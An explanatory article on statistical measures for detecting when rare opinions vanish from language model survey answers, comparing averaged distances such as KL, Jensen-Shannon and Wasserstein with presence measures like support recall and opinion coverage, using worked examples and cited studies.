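# Statistics for detecting when rare opinions disappear from language model outputs

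## What it means for a rare opinion to disappear

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked these models survey questions and compared the answers with people's. Some want a cheap substitute for a poll, which they call silicon sampling. Others want to know whose views chatbots express when the public asks about guns or immigration. Both groups need to measure how closely a model's spread of opinions matches a population's.

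Common measures reduce the comparison between a model's answers and the public's to one number per question. A rare opinion contributes little to that number, so the number barely changes when the opinion disappears. A model can therefore agree closely with the public on average but never produce a view that one person in twenty holds. Other statistics respond directly to the loss, but they need clear definitions of an opinion's share, rarity and disappearance.

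### Human shares and model shares

A survey question with a fixed list of answers yields a share for each answer. Respondents never mirror the population exactly, so pollsters give more weight to people from groups that the sample underrepresents. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, added up the weights of the respondents who chose each answer to 1,498 questions from Pew Research's US polls. The result is the human share, p, which is the fraction of a stated population that holds an opinion. P is the full list of human shares for one question.

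A model's answers have shares too, because they vary from one draw to the next. The simplest way to measure these shares is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) illustrates this with a question about trust in vaccines, to which the model returns a single answer each time. That study drew five answers per question, so the smallest share it could measure above zero was 20 percent, which is far too coarse for a view that 5 percent of people hold. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters instead of counting answers.

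Researchers can also ask the model to state the percentages itself. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that stated percentages tend to be closer to the human ones than percentages counted from the model's answers. But stated percentages describe a population, not how often a user will meet each view. That rate is the model share, q, the probability that the model expresses an opinion under a specified prompt and decoding setting (the rule for picking text from the probabilities). Q is the full list of these shares.

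Suppose a survey asks how much people trust vaccines and offers five ordered answers. The figures below are invented. The last column is the average answer, scored from 1 ("completely") to 5 ("not at all").

| | Completely | A lot | Somewhat | Not much | Not at all | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (P) | 50% | 30% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 1.77 |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.70 |
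| Model C | 30% | 50% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 1.97 |

Model B matches people exactly on the two most popular answers but never gives either of the distrustful ones. The 6 percent of its answers that should have been distrustful are "somewhat" instead. Model C gives all five answers, with the three least popular at the right rates, but swaps the rates of the two most popular. B's average answer is closer to people's than C's, even though B has erased two opinions.

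### Four changes that are easy to confuse

An opinion disappears when people hold it but its model share is zero or below a floor the researcher has stated. In model B, this happened to "not much" and "not at all".

An opinion can also become rarer without vanishing. If the share of a model's answers that say "not much" fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, someone who asked a few hundred times would still expect to see that answer. This drop counts as a disappearance if the floor is 2 percent but not if it is 0.1 percent, so anyone claiming that an opinion has disappeared has to state the floor.

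Narrowing is a property of the whole distribution. Researchers measure it with the standard deviation, the typical distance of answers from their average, or with Shannon entropy, −Σ q log₂ q, which is zero when every answer is the same and highest when all answers are equally common. The entropy of P is 1.70 bits. A model with shares of 80, 15, 4, 0.8 and 0.2 percent has an entropy of only 0.93 bits, but it still expresses all five opinions. A model with shares of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent has lost "not at all", yet it looks more diverse than the public because its entropy is 1.85 bits and its standard deviation is larger than that of P.

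When two large opinions swap shares, as in model C, the model misrepresents what most people think, but no minority opinion loses any share. The entropy stays at exactly 1.70 bits because it doesn't depend on which answer has which share.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports both narrowing and disappearance. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey thirty times on 27 questions. The model's average answers lay about 0.4 standard deviations from the human averages, which the paper calls moderately faithful. Across the questions, however, its answers had only 23 or 24 percent of the human standard deviation, depending on how the questions were batched. For most questions, this shows that the answers bunched together, but not which answers, if any, disappeared. On eight questions the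 standard deviation was zero, which means the model always gave the same answer and every other view that Singaporeans gave was missing from its output.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) treated the two questions separately in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had models answer as members of demographic groups, with each simulated person picking one option. They then computed the entropy of the answers and counted the options that nobody picked across 964 survey questions. Entropy was low, and many options were never picked. They suspect that their setup worsened the problem, because they defined each simulated person by a single attribute, such as "female", so little distinguished one from another. The count of unpicked options does not by itself show how many real people would have chosen them.

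### A true zero and a zero count

An opinion may be absent from a sample of a model's answers because the model cannot express it, or because the model expresses it so rarely that the sample did not include it.

An exact zero rarely comes from the model's own probabilities, because the softmax function that turns its internal scores into probabilities cannot output zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) notes that some researchers regard this property as a defect. Exact zeros usually arise during decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here a cutoff, not a human share). In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that, across five open models, top-k sampling with k set to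 10 excluded about 18 percent of the tokens that human writers had used, and top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 excluded about 8 percent.

In free text, a writer can put the same opinion in many ways, but when a model answers a survey question with one letter, removing that letter removes the opinion. Suppose a model's internal probabilities equal P and its answers are drawn with top-p sampling at 0.9. The first two answers add up to 80 percent and the third brings the total to 94, so top-p sampling keeps only those three. The shares of "not much" and "not at all" drop to exactly zero, and the remaining shares rescale to about 53, 32 and 15 percent. The model's answers now look much like B's, even though its internal probabilities matched the public's exactly.

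Temperature instead raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a temperature below 1 favours the likely answers without removing any. The exception is the limit of zero, where the model always picks the likeliest answer. At a temperature of 0.5, "not much" falls from 5 percent to 0.7 percent and "not at all" from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, or one answer in 3,600. A researcher who collected 1,000 independent answers would have about a three in four chance of seeing no "not at all", even though its model share is still above zero.

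*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) defines an option as having zero coverage at a given sample size when no simulated respondent selects it. Zero coverage does not mean the option is impossible. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, asked panels of up to 500 simulated respondents questions that allowed several answers. In the three surveys where the simulated and real populations matched, 66 of 128 combinations of model and option received no selections. Some of the missing options were not rare among real people. Two of five models produced nobody who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1 percent of real US respondents had.

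Sampling luck is a poor explanation for a gap of that size. Still, the 500 respondents amounted to only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and repeats of a prompt gave nearly the same answer, so the panels held far fewer than 500 independent answers. When Doudkin asked the same models for the probability of each option, none came out at zero, but this is limited reassurance because even a tiny stated probability counts as nonzero. A zero count is evidence of disappearance, and it is stronger when it rests on more independent answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which dealt with choices among some 300 airports, estimates that measuring the rarest answers reliably takes thousands of queries per distribution.

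Training can also remove opinions, because a model that learns from earlier models' output may never see an opinion that the output happened to leave out. Training on majority preferences can have a similar effect. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) presents early evidence that standard alignment methods make a model's spread of answers match the public's less well.

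### What counts as rare

A rare opinion is one whose human share is above zero but below a stated threshold. The data do not determine what that threshold should be. With a threshold of 10 percent, both opinions that disappeared from model B's outputs are rare. With a threshold of 5 percent, only "not at all" is rare, because the human share of "not much" is exactly 5 percent.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In a widely reported US poll from late 2025, 24 percent agreed that there are some instances where political violence is justified. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people what they had meant. Many had been thinking of legal pressure or of past struggles abroad. In other surveys, with direct questions about present-day violence in the United States, about 3 percent expressed support.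 Under a 5 percent threshold, a model that never endorses political violence has therefore lost a common opinion if the first question is used, but a rare one if the direct question is used.

Then there is the population. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a nationally representative US survey, found support for political violence most prevalent at the ideological extremes, so its share depends on whom one counts. The national share is a weighted average of the group shares. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as

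P(y) = Σ w(g) · P(y | g),

where w(g) is the fraction of the population in group g and P(y | g) is the share of that group holding opinion y. The groups must not overlap and must cover everyone. Suppose a religious minority makes up 2 percent of a country, and 40 percent of its members hold a view that only 0.2 percent of everyone else holds. The national share is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 1 percent. A model that drops the view has lost a sliver of national opinion and two fifths of that community's.

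A model can match the national figure even when it reverses the opinions of the groups within the country. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups favour an option at rates of 80 and 20 percent, but the model gives them rates of 20 and 80 percent, so the national figure is 50 percent in both cases.

### Two goals, and what fails under each

Whether the disappearance of a rare opinion counts as a failure depends on what the model is supposed to do. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism as giving each answer as often as a stated population does, so that q is close to p for every opinion. Overton pluralism requires that a response, or a set of responses taken together, include every reasonable answer, but it sets no target for how often each one appears.

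Under distributional pluralism all four changes are errors, and model C is arguably worse than model B because a fifth of its answers are misplaced, compared with 6 percent of B's. A pollster who wanted a forecast would have good reason to prefer B. Under Overton pluralism C is better than B, because C's answers, collected over many draws, include every view people hold, while B's leave out two views however many are drawn. Shrinking and narrowing do no harm by this standard as long as each view still appears in the set of answers being judged. But a user who asks once and reads one short answer gets only a single view from C, as from any other model. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tie Overton pluralism to long answers that can lay out several positions.

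For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer can be reasonable because "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, and they suggest setting a minimum level of support, which is another form of the threshold. If that minimum is 10 percent, the window for the vaccine question contains only the first three answers. B gives all three, so it passes.

Even after settling which views belong in the window, one has to decide how heavily to penalize a missing view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found six viewpoints on gun control among their US participants. A response that reflected only two of them, held by about 61 and 5 percent, would score 0.33 if each viewpoint counts equally and 0.66 if each counts by its prevalence. They offer the weighted score for questions with many very rare views, where an equal count may be impractical. But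 with this weighting, the loss of a rare view again barely changes the score.

Variety is not valuable in itself under either goal. Wu and Bodhwani point out that where people agree, a concentrated output is correct. For example, GPT-5.4 showed no variation on the Singaporean item about whether terrorism is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1, and the human average was 1.29, so the concentration was mostly right. But an average of 1.29 means that at least 3 percent of respondents chose a higher number, because no answer can exceed 1 by more than nine points.

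## Distances that average over opinions: KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein

Checking whether a model gives each answer as often as people do requires a measure of how far Q lies from P. The common measures all work in roughly the same way. They score each answer by the gap between its human and model shares, then add up the scores. A rare opinion adds little to the total, as some short algebra shows.

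### The cost of erasing one opinion

Suppose a fraction e of people hold an opinion that a model never expresses. The model instead gives a more popular answer, which a fraction L of people hold, so that answer makes up L + e of the model's outputs. Every other opinion has the same share among people as in the model's outputs.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|.

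Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for Q to match P. Two shares differ here, each by e, so the total variation is e.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two shares. It has two directions, which differ in whose shares serve as the weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q) and KL(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q/p).

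KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2 (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). KL(Q‖P) weights each answer by the model's share, so the erased opinion has weight zero and adds nothing. The whole divergence comes from the answer that absorbed it, which contributes (L + e) ln((L + e)/L), or about e nats when e is small beside L. KL(P‖Q) weights by the human shares instead, so the erased opinion adds e ln(e/0), which is infinite however small e is.

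The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both lists with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The erased opinion has a share of e/2 in M, so it adds ½ e ln 2 nats, or e/2 bits. The terms for the answer that absorbed it nearly cancel, leaving about e²/8L nats. The divergence is therefore about e/2 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Many studies report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

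None of these three takes account of the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues give an example of why that matters. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always says "not at all", but KL and total variation treat the two models as equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement that turns one list into the other, where moving a share by one step along the answer scale costs that share. For N equally spaced answers,

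W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where F(k) is the combined share of the first k answers. Erasing an opinion costs e times the number of steps its share moves.

If a model drops a view that 1 percent of people hold and adds that 1 percent to a neighbouring answer that half of people give, total variation is 0.01, KL(Q‖P) is 0.01 nats, Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.005 bits and Wasserstein distance is 0.01 steps.

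### Models B and C under each distance

Model B's shares of the two distrustful answers are too low by 0.05 and 0.01, and its share of "somewhat" is too high by 0.06, so its total variation is ½(0.05 + 0.01 + 0.06) = 0.06. Model C's two largest shares are each off by 0.20, so its total variation is 0.20.

For KL(Q‖P), model B has only one nonzero term, 0.20 ln(0.20/0.14) = 0.071 nats. Model C has two, 0.30 ln(0.30/0.50) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.102 nats.

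The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0235 nats for B, whose midpoint shares on the last three answers are 0.17, 0.025 and 0.005. It is 0.0253 nats for C, whose midpoint shares on the first two answers are both 0.40.

The Wasserstein distance here is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The running totals are 50, 80, 94 and 99 percent for people and 50, 80, 100 and 100 percent for B. The gaps of 6 points and 1 point add up to a distance of 0.07 steps. C's running totals differ from people's only after the first answer, by 20 points, which gives a distance of 0.20 steps.

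The literature also uses two related measures, Pearson's chi-square and the Hellinger distance. Pearson's chi-square is Σ (q − p)²/p, with the human share p in the denominator. The Hellinger distance is the square root of ½ Σ (√p − √q)². The last column of the table gives the shift from "completely" to "a lot" that would produce the same distance as B's loss of its two distrustful answers.

| Distance | Model B | Model C | Shift with the same cost as B's loss |
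| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.06 | 0.20 | 6 points |
| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 7 points |
| Pearson's chi-square | 0.086 | 0.213 | 13 points |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | 0.071 | 0.102 | 17 points |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.0235 | 0.0253 | 19 points |
| Hellinger | 0.181 | 0.159 | 23 points |
| KL(P‖Q), nats | infinite | 0.102 | none |

B is closer to people than C is under total variation, Wasserstein, KL(Q‖P), Jensen-Shannon and chi-square, although B has erased two opinions and C has erased none.

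The margins differ a great deal, however. Total variation puts C more than three times as far from people as B, while Jensen-Shannon puts them at almost the same distance. KL, Jensen-Shannon, chi-square and squared Hellinger grow roughly with the square of the shift when a share moves between two large answers, but in proportion to an opinion's share when that opinion disappears. Losing a small opinion therefore increases these distances more than a shift of the same size between large answers. If C had moved 19 points instead of 20, Jensen-Shannon would have put it closer to people than B.

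Hellinger distance goes a little further in the same direction and places C closer than B. This ranking depends on the size of B's loss. If a model lost only "not at all" and that answer's 1 percent moved to "not much", its Hellinger distance would be 0.07, less than half of C's.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on where the lost share goes, and is smallest when an extreme opinion's share moves to the neighbouring answer. If B's distrustful answers had become "completely" instead of "somewhat", the distance would be 0.19, nearly as large as C's, while total variation would still be 0.06.

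### Why KL(P‖Q) is only a partial cure

The infinite value for B in the table shows only that some opinion has disappeared. The value would be infinite whether the model had lost a view held by one person in 10,000 or one held by half the public. A single question with an infinite value makes the average over a thousand questions infinite.

The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count before the shares are computed. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers from each model, gets exactly the expected counts, and adds 0.5 to each count. B's counts of 50, 30, 20, 0 and 0 become 50.5, 30.5, 20.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so each erased opinion now has a model share of 0.49 percent. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.083 nats for B and 0.102 for C, which makes B look closer to people.

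With 1,000 answers, the same 0.5 is only 0.05 percent of the total. B's divergence rises to 0.21 nats while C's stays at 0.102, so C now looks closer. The order changes at about 145 answers, even though neither model's answer rates change.

A fixed floor has a similar problem. If the researcher replaces B's zeros with one in a million, its divergence is 0.58 nats, but with one in a trillion it is 1.41. Each tenfold cut in the floor adds 0.14 nats, which is ln 10 times the 6 percent of people whose opinions are missing. Two studies that use KL(P‖Q) are comparable only if they smooth in the same way and, when they add a constant to counts, use the same number of answers.

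Others avoid an infinite KL divergence by reversing its direction. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) studies a shortcut in which a language model keeps only the k largest of the weights it gives to earlier words and rescales them. The divergence of the full list from the shortened one is infinite, so the paper uses the divergence of the shortened list from the full one. When a cut removes a total share e and rescales the rest, this reversed divergence is −ln(1 − e). For a model whose internal probabilities equal P but whose decoding removes the two rarest answers, it is 0.062 nats. When e is small, the reversed divergence is close to e, which is the value total variation gives.

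Engineers who check compressed models face the same difficulty with single words. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities before and after quantization, a form of compression that stores a model's numbers less precisely. It keeps only the top k tokens of each version and rescales their probabilities. A single token in the original's list but not in the compressed model's would then make the divergence infinite. The paper keeps so few tokens largely to save storage. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, a full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes at every position, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. The paper also argues that the other tokens hardly matter, because in practice a model almost never produces them. Ignoring them makes sense for judging whether compression has damaged a model's ordinary output, but it removes rare answers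 from the comparison.

### From one question to a thousand

Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern for scoring models against surveys. In the OpinionQA dataset, Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance for each question by its largest possible value, N − 1, subtract the result from 1, and average over the questions:

alignment = mean of [1 − W(P, Q)/(N − 1)].

A perfect match scores 1. The formula leaves out refusals, which the paper compares separately. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the paper places it at the average position of the other answers. On the vaccine question, B scores 0.983 and C scores 0.95.

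The other dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, covers many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,556 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions, though they note that other measures would also work. With base-2 logarithms, B scores 0.816 and C scores 0.809. With natural logarithms, they score 0.847 and 0.841. Because of this difference, Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the logarithm base and whether they took the square root.

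Researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance to study human disagreement before chatbots became common. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared models with 100 people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper used Jensen-Shannon distance as its main measure and KL as a secondary one because Jensen-Shannon distance, unlike KL, is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

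Averaging over questions further reduces the effect of a lost opinion on the score. Suppose a view that 2 percent of people hold disappears from a model's answers on 100 of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions. The mean total variation rises by 100 × 0.02/1,498, or about 0.0013. It would rise by the same amount if the model's answers to two questions went from matching people's exactly to not overlapping with them at all. If each question has five answers and the lost 2 percent moves to a neighbouring answer, OpinionQA's score falls by about 0.0003, which is smaller than the 0.001 precision to which Santurkar and colleagues report scores.

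The square root in the Jensen-Shannon distance makes small losses more visible, but mainly for models that are otherwise nearly perfect. Losing a view held by 2 percent of people adds about 0.01 bits to the divergence, which raises the distance from 0 to about 0.1, a noticeable change on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is already at a distance of 0.3 on that question, the same loss raises it only to about 0.316. Across the 1,498 questions, 100 such losses raise the average distance by about 0.007 if the distances on the affected questions start at 0, and by about 0.001 if they start at 0.3.

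An average can improve while a widely held view disappears from the answers to a particular question. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, its answers moved closer to Russians' overall. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the prompted model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it. Without the prompt, the model had instead given "morally unacceptable" only 0.8 percent, although about 31 percent of Russians chose that answer.

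Averages over groups of people have the same weakness. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used a normalised Wasserstein distance to compare three open models with World Values Survey respondents in the United States, Poland and China. They compared 63 profiles defined by country, sex, age and education, then lightly retrained each model on the five it matched worst. For the Polish model Bielik, this reduced the measured distance by 16.8 percent, and all five targets improved. But the 16.8 percent figure does not show that the worst-matched profiles changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese, with no profile on both lists.

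### Later studies that keep these scores

Czolgowski and Iyasele call OpinionQA's formula the standard metric in the field, and several recent studies keep its general form but change the distance. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied this general form to seven reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Elle allowed any distance divided by its maximum in place of W/(N − 1), and used Wasserstein for ordered answers and the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. The paper's review of earlier work lists studies that used KL, Euclidean distance and correlation, so scores from different studies are often on different scales.

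Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, adapted OpinionQA's approach for surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance as their main measures. They found that popular models generally agreed with public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. They scored religious questions separately, because a single average over all the questions would have mixed the two results.

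Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) also average a distance over questions in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, but they argue that this is a weak test. They compared two ways of making a model answer like a particular group, using 193 World Values Survey questions and 500 answers per question. Training on text by members of the group gave the better match on individual questions. Describing the group in the prompt was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, though neither method came close to matching people's combinations of answers. A rare combination of opinions can disappear without changing any per-question distance. For example, if 20 percent of people hold one view, 20 percent hold another and 5 percent hold both, a model can match both 20 percent figures without ever producing a respondent who holds both views.

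### Evidence from next-token probabilities

Researchers who compare models' next-token probabilities often leave out unlikely tokens. Their results show that the tail of a distribution usually adds little to an aggregate distance.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how similarly a model treats two test questions by adding both directions of KL between its predicted tokens. They did this for the questions in 18 benchmarks with the model OLMo 2 7B, once with the full vocabulary and once with only the 50 likeliest tokens for each question. The two sets of similarities correlated at about 0.95 or higher on every benchmark, and at 0.998 on one. They conclude that likely tokens govern the divergence. This is surprising because their sum includes the direction of KL that is most sensitive to near-zero shares. But a high correlation means only that the two versions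 order pairs of questions similarly, and their values may still differ. The result also comes from one model, and it concerns rare tokens, which are not the same as rare opinions. An opinion that 5 percent of people hold may be a likely token on a multiple-choice question with five answers.

*Focus on the Core* (2026) proves that leaving out a set of tokens changes the Jensen-Shannon divergence by at most ln 2 times their combined share in the midpoint M, and describes the error as negligible in practice. Leaving out an erased opinion changes the divergence by exactly this maximum. B's two lost opinions have a combined share of 0.03 in M, so they contribute 0.03 × ln 2 = 0.021 nats, most of B's total of 0.0235. The error is negligible only if the omitted share is too, and that depends on how much one cares about the people who hold those opinions.

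Instead of dropping the tail, some researchers merge it into a single category, as pollsters do when they report "other". According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), merging lowers KL by exactly the tail's share multiplied by the divergence inside the tail. Suppose 5 percent of people answer "not much" and 1 percent answer "not at all", while a model gives these answers 6 percent and zero and matches people on the other three. KL(Q‖P) is then 0.06 ln(0.06/0.05), or 0.011 nats. If the researcher merges the two distrustful answers, people and model both have 6 percent in the merged category, so KL(Q‖P) falls to zero, as does KL(P‖Q), which was infinite.

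The tail may contribute little to the distance, but how training handles it can still affect a model's performance and the variety of its answers. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities, often by reducing the KL between them. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computed KL over the student's likeliest tokens plus one merged category for the rest. The merged category contributed little to the total, yet leaving it out made the student perform worse. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that restricting the comparison to the top k tokens could noticeably change the variety of the student's output. When the top k were chosen by the student's probabilities, merging the rest produced more varied output as k got smaller, while dropping the rest and rescaling made little difference, at least early in training. When they were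 chosen by the teacher's probabilities, the early pattern reversed.

### When two distances disagree

A survey of computer security staff shows how much the choice of distance can affect a study's conclusions. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who handle security alarms, with ten runs per model. Each model's distributions hardly varied between runs, so random variation does not explain the gap between models and people. Under Jensen-Shannon, the models looked close to the practitioners. Under Pearson's chi-square, most looked far away, and the models ranked in a very different order. The paper's explanation is that the models matched the general shape of the human answers but gave rare options too large a share, which chi-square penalizes heavily.

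Some of the gap comes from the different scales. The study reports Jensen-Shannon divergence as one minus the divergence, and chi-square as 1/(1 + χ²). Model C, which gives every rare opinion exactly its human share, scores 0.96 on the first scale (in bits) and 0.82 on the second, so a lower chi-square score alone doesn't show that rare options are the problem. The change in the ranking is better evidence that the distances were sensitive to different errors, since a change of scale alone would not usually reorder the models.

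Chi-square with the human share in the denominator, as in the study's year-by-year comparisons, magnifies errors on rare opinions, but mostly when the model overstates them. If a model gives 11 percent to an opinion that 1 percent of people hold, that opinion adds 0.10²/0.01 = 1 to the statistic. If the model erases the opinion, the opinion adds only 0.01²/0.01 = 0.01, because an erased opinion always adds exactly its human share. Putting the model share in the denominator instead makes the term for an erased opinion infinite, which brings back the smoothing problem.

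With only 20 practitioners, the rarest option that anyone chose has a human share of 5 percent. The study can show that models give too large a share to options that one or two people picked, but it provides no information about rarer views.

### What averaged distances do well

A model that gave each of the five vaccine answers 20 percent of the time would pass any test of whether every opinion is present, but it would answer "not at all" twenty times as often as people do. Its total variation is 0.40 and its Wasserstein distance is 1.23 steps, both far larger than B's or C's. These distances are more useful than a test of presence for someone who wants a forecast of public opinion.

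Aggregate distances also respond when a model collapses onto one answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of some groups, such as giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Averaged over many questions, its alignment with political moderates was 0.705, against 0.822 for ada, an older OpenAI model without such training.

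Stability is another advantage. Moving 1 percent of a model's answers from one option to another changes total variation by at most 0.01, and the Wasserstein distance by at most 0.01 times the number of steps between the two options. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein also stay finite when the model's share for an option is zero. For this reason, *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) uses Wasserstein to compare the size of simulated extreme events, where empty categories can make KL unstable. According to the same paper, KL also weights each mismatch by its true probability, so it may hardly respond to errors in the far tail.

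On a single question, a small distance limits how common an erased opinion can be. If a model erases an opinion with human share p, total variation and KL(Q‖P) are each at least p, Wasserstein is at least p steps, and Jensen-Shannon is at least p/2 bits. If the shares are accurate, a total variation of 0.03 therefore means that the model has not erased any opinion held by more than 3 percent of people. This guarantee does not cover rarer opinions, and it is much weaker for an average over questions. A mean total variation of 0.001 over 1,498 questions is compatible with a complete mismatch on one of them.

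*Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) addresses a similar problem in simulations by reporting two errors, one for the whole distribution and one for the region beyond the 95th percentile, where it compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. In one case, further training reduced the overall error while the tail error rose slightly. For opinions, Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing an overall distance with a direct check for missing answers. In their example, 70, 20 and 10 percent of people choose each of three answers, while a model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of people chose.

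## Recall and coverage when the possible answers are listed

When a question has a fixed list of answers, a researcher can look for missing opinions by marking every answer that the model never gives. Several statistics summarize these marks. They depend on whether the model gives an answer, not on how often, so swapping the two largest opinions does not lower model C's score, and model B loses points only for the two opinions it erased.

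### Four summaries of one check

Support recall is the total human share of the opinions to which the model gives any probability:

support recall = Σ p, over the opinions with q > 0.

B gives the three most popular answers, so its support recall is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.94. C gives all five and scores 1.00. The remainder, 0.06 for B and 0 for C, is the unexpressed human share. If each respondent chose one answer, this is the fraction of people whose answer the model never gives.

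Opinion coverage counts opinions instead of people:

opinion coverage = (number of opinions with p > 0 and q > 0) ÷ (number of opinions with p > 0).

B covers 3 of 5 opinions and C covers 5 of 5.

The crudest summary is the number of zero-count options, which are listed answers that never occur in a sample of the model's output. B has two, and C has none if the sample is large enough. Counting them requires no human data, so a researcher can do it even for questions no pollster has asked. But without human data, the researcher can't tell whether a zero-count option is an opinion the model has lost or an answer nobody would give.

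Researchers rarely know q exactly, so they usually estimate all four summaries from a sample. A sample of 100 answers from C has a 37 percent chance of containing no "not at all" answers, in which case C's measured coverage is at most 4 of 5.

Support recall is closely related to total variation, which equals the sum of p − q over every answer the model gives less often than people do. The unexpressed human share is the part of that sum from answers the model never gives. It accounts for all of B's total variation of 0.06 and none of C's 0.20.

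### Counting people and counting opinions

Support recall and opinion coverage can differ widely. Suppose a question has 20 answers, and 81 percent of people choose one of them while 1 percent choose each of the other 19. A model that always gives the popular answer has a support recall of 0.81 but covers only 1 of the 20 opinions. On the vaccine question, a model that lost only "not at all" and one that lost only "a lot" would both cover 4 of 5 opinions, although one leaves out 1 percent of people and the other 30 percent.

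Support recall is the better choice for a pollster who wants to know how much of the public a simulated panel leaves out. Opinion coverage is better for someone using a model to find out which positions exist, perhaps to prepare for a debate or test a questionnaire, because that person needs a view held by 1 percent of people as much as one held by 50 percent. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish estimating how common each view is from giving every view equal visibility. They note that a tool for public deliberation may deliberately highlight neglected views.

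Opinion coverage depends on how finely the questionnaire divides opinions, a weakness that support recall partly avoids. If the vaccine survey had merged "not much" and "not at all" into one answer, B would cover 3 of 4 opinions instead of 3 of 5, even though the same people would be left out. Its support recall would still be 0.94. But if the survey had merged "not much" with "somewhat", which B does give, B's support recall would rise to 0.99.

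Like the averaged distances, support recall changes little when a rare opinion disappears. Losing a view held by 1 percent of people lowers it by only 0.01. One remedy is to compute recall for rare opinions alone. If an opinion counts as rare when less than 10 percent of people hold it, 6 percent of people hold rare opinions on vaccines. B expresses none of those opinions, so its recall is 0 for rare opinions, compared with 0.94 for all opinions.

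### Categories that vanish from synthetic tables

Much of the work on presence measures comes from research on synthetic tables, artificial records that imitate confidential ones such as medical files. A generator can drop a rare diagnosis or nationality just as a language model can drop a rare opinion. *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025) defines category coverage, the equivalent of opinion coverage, as the fraction of categories in the real data that occur at least once in the synthetic data.

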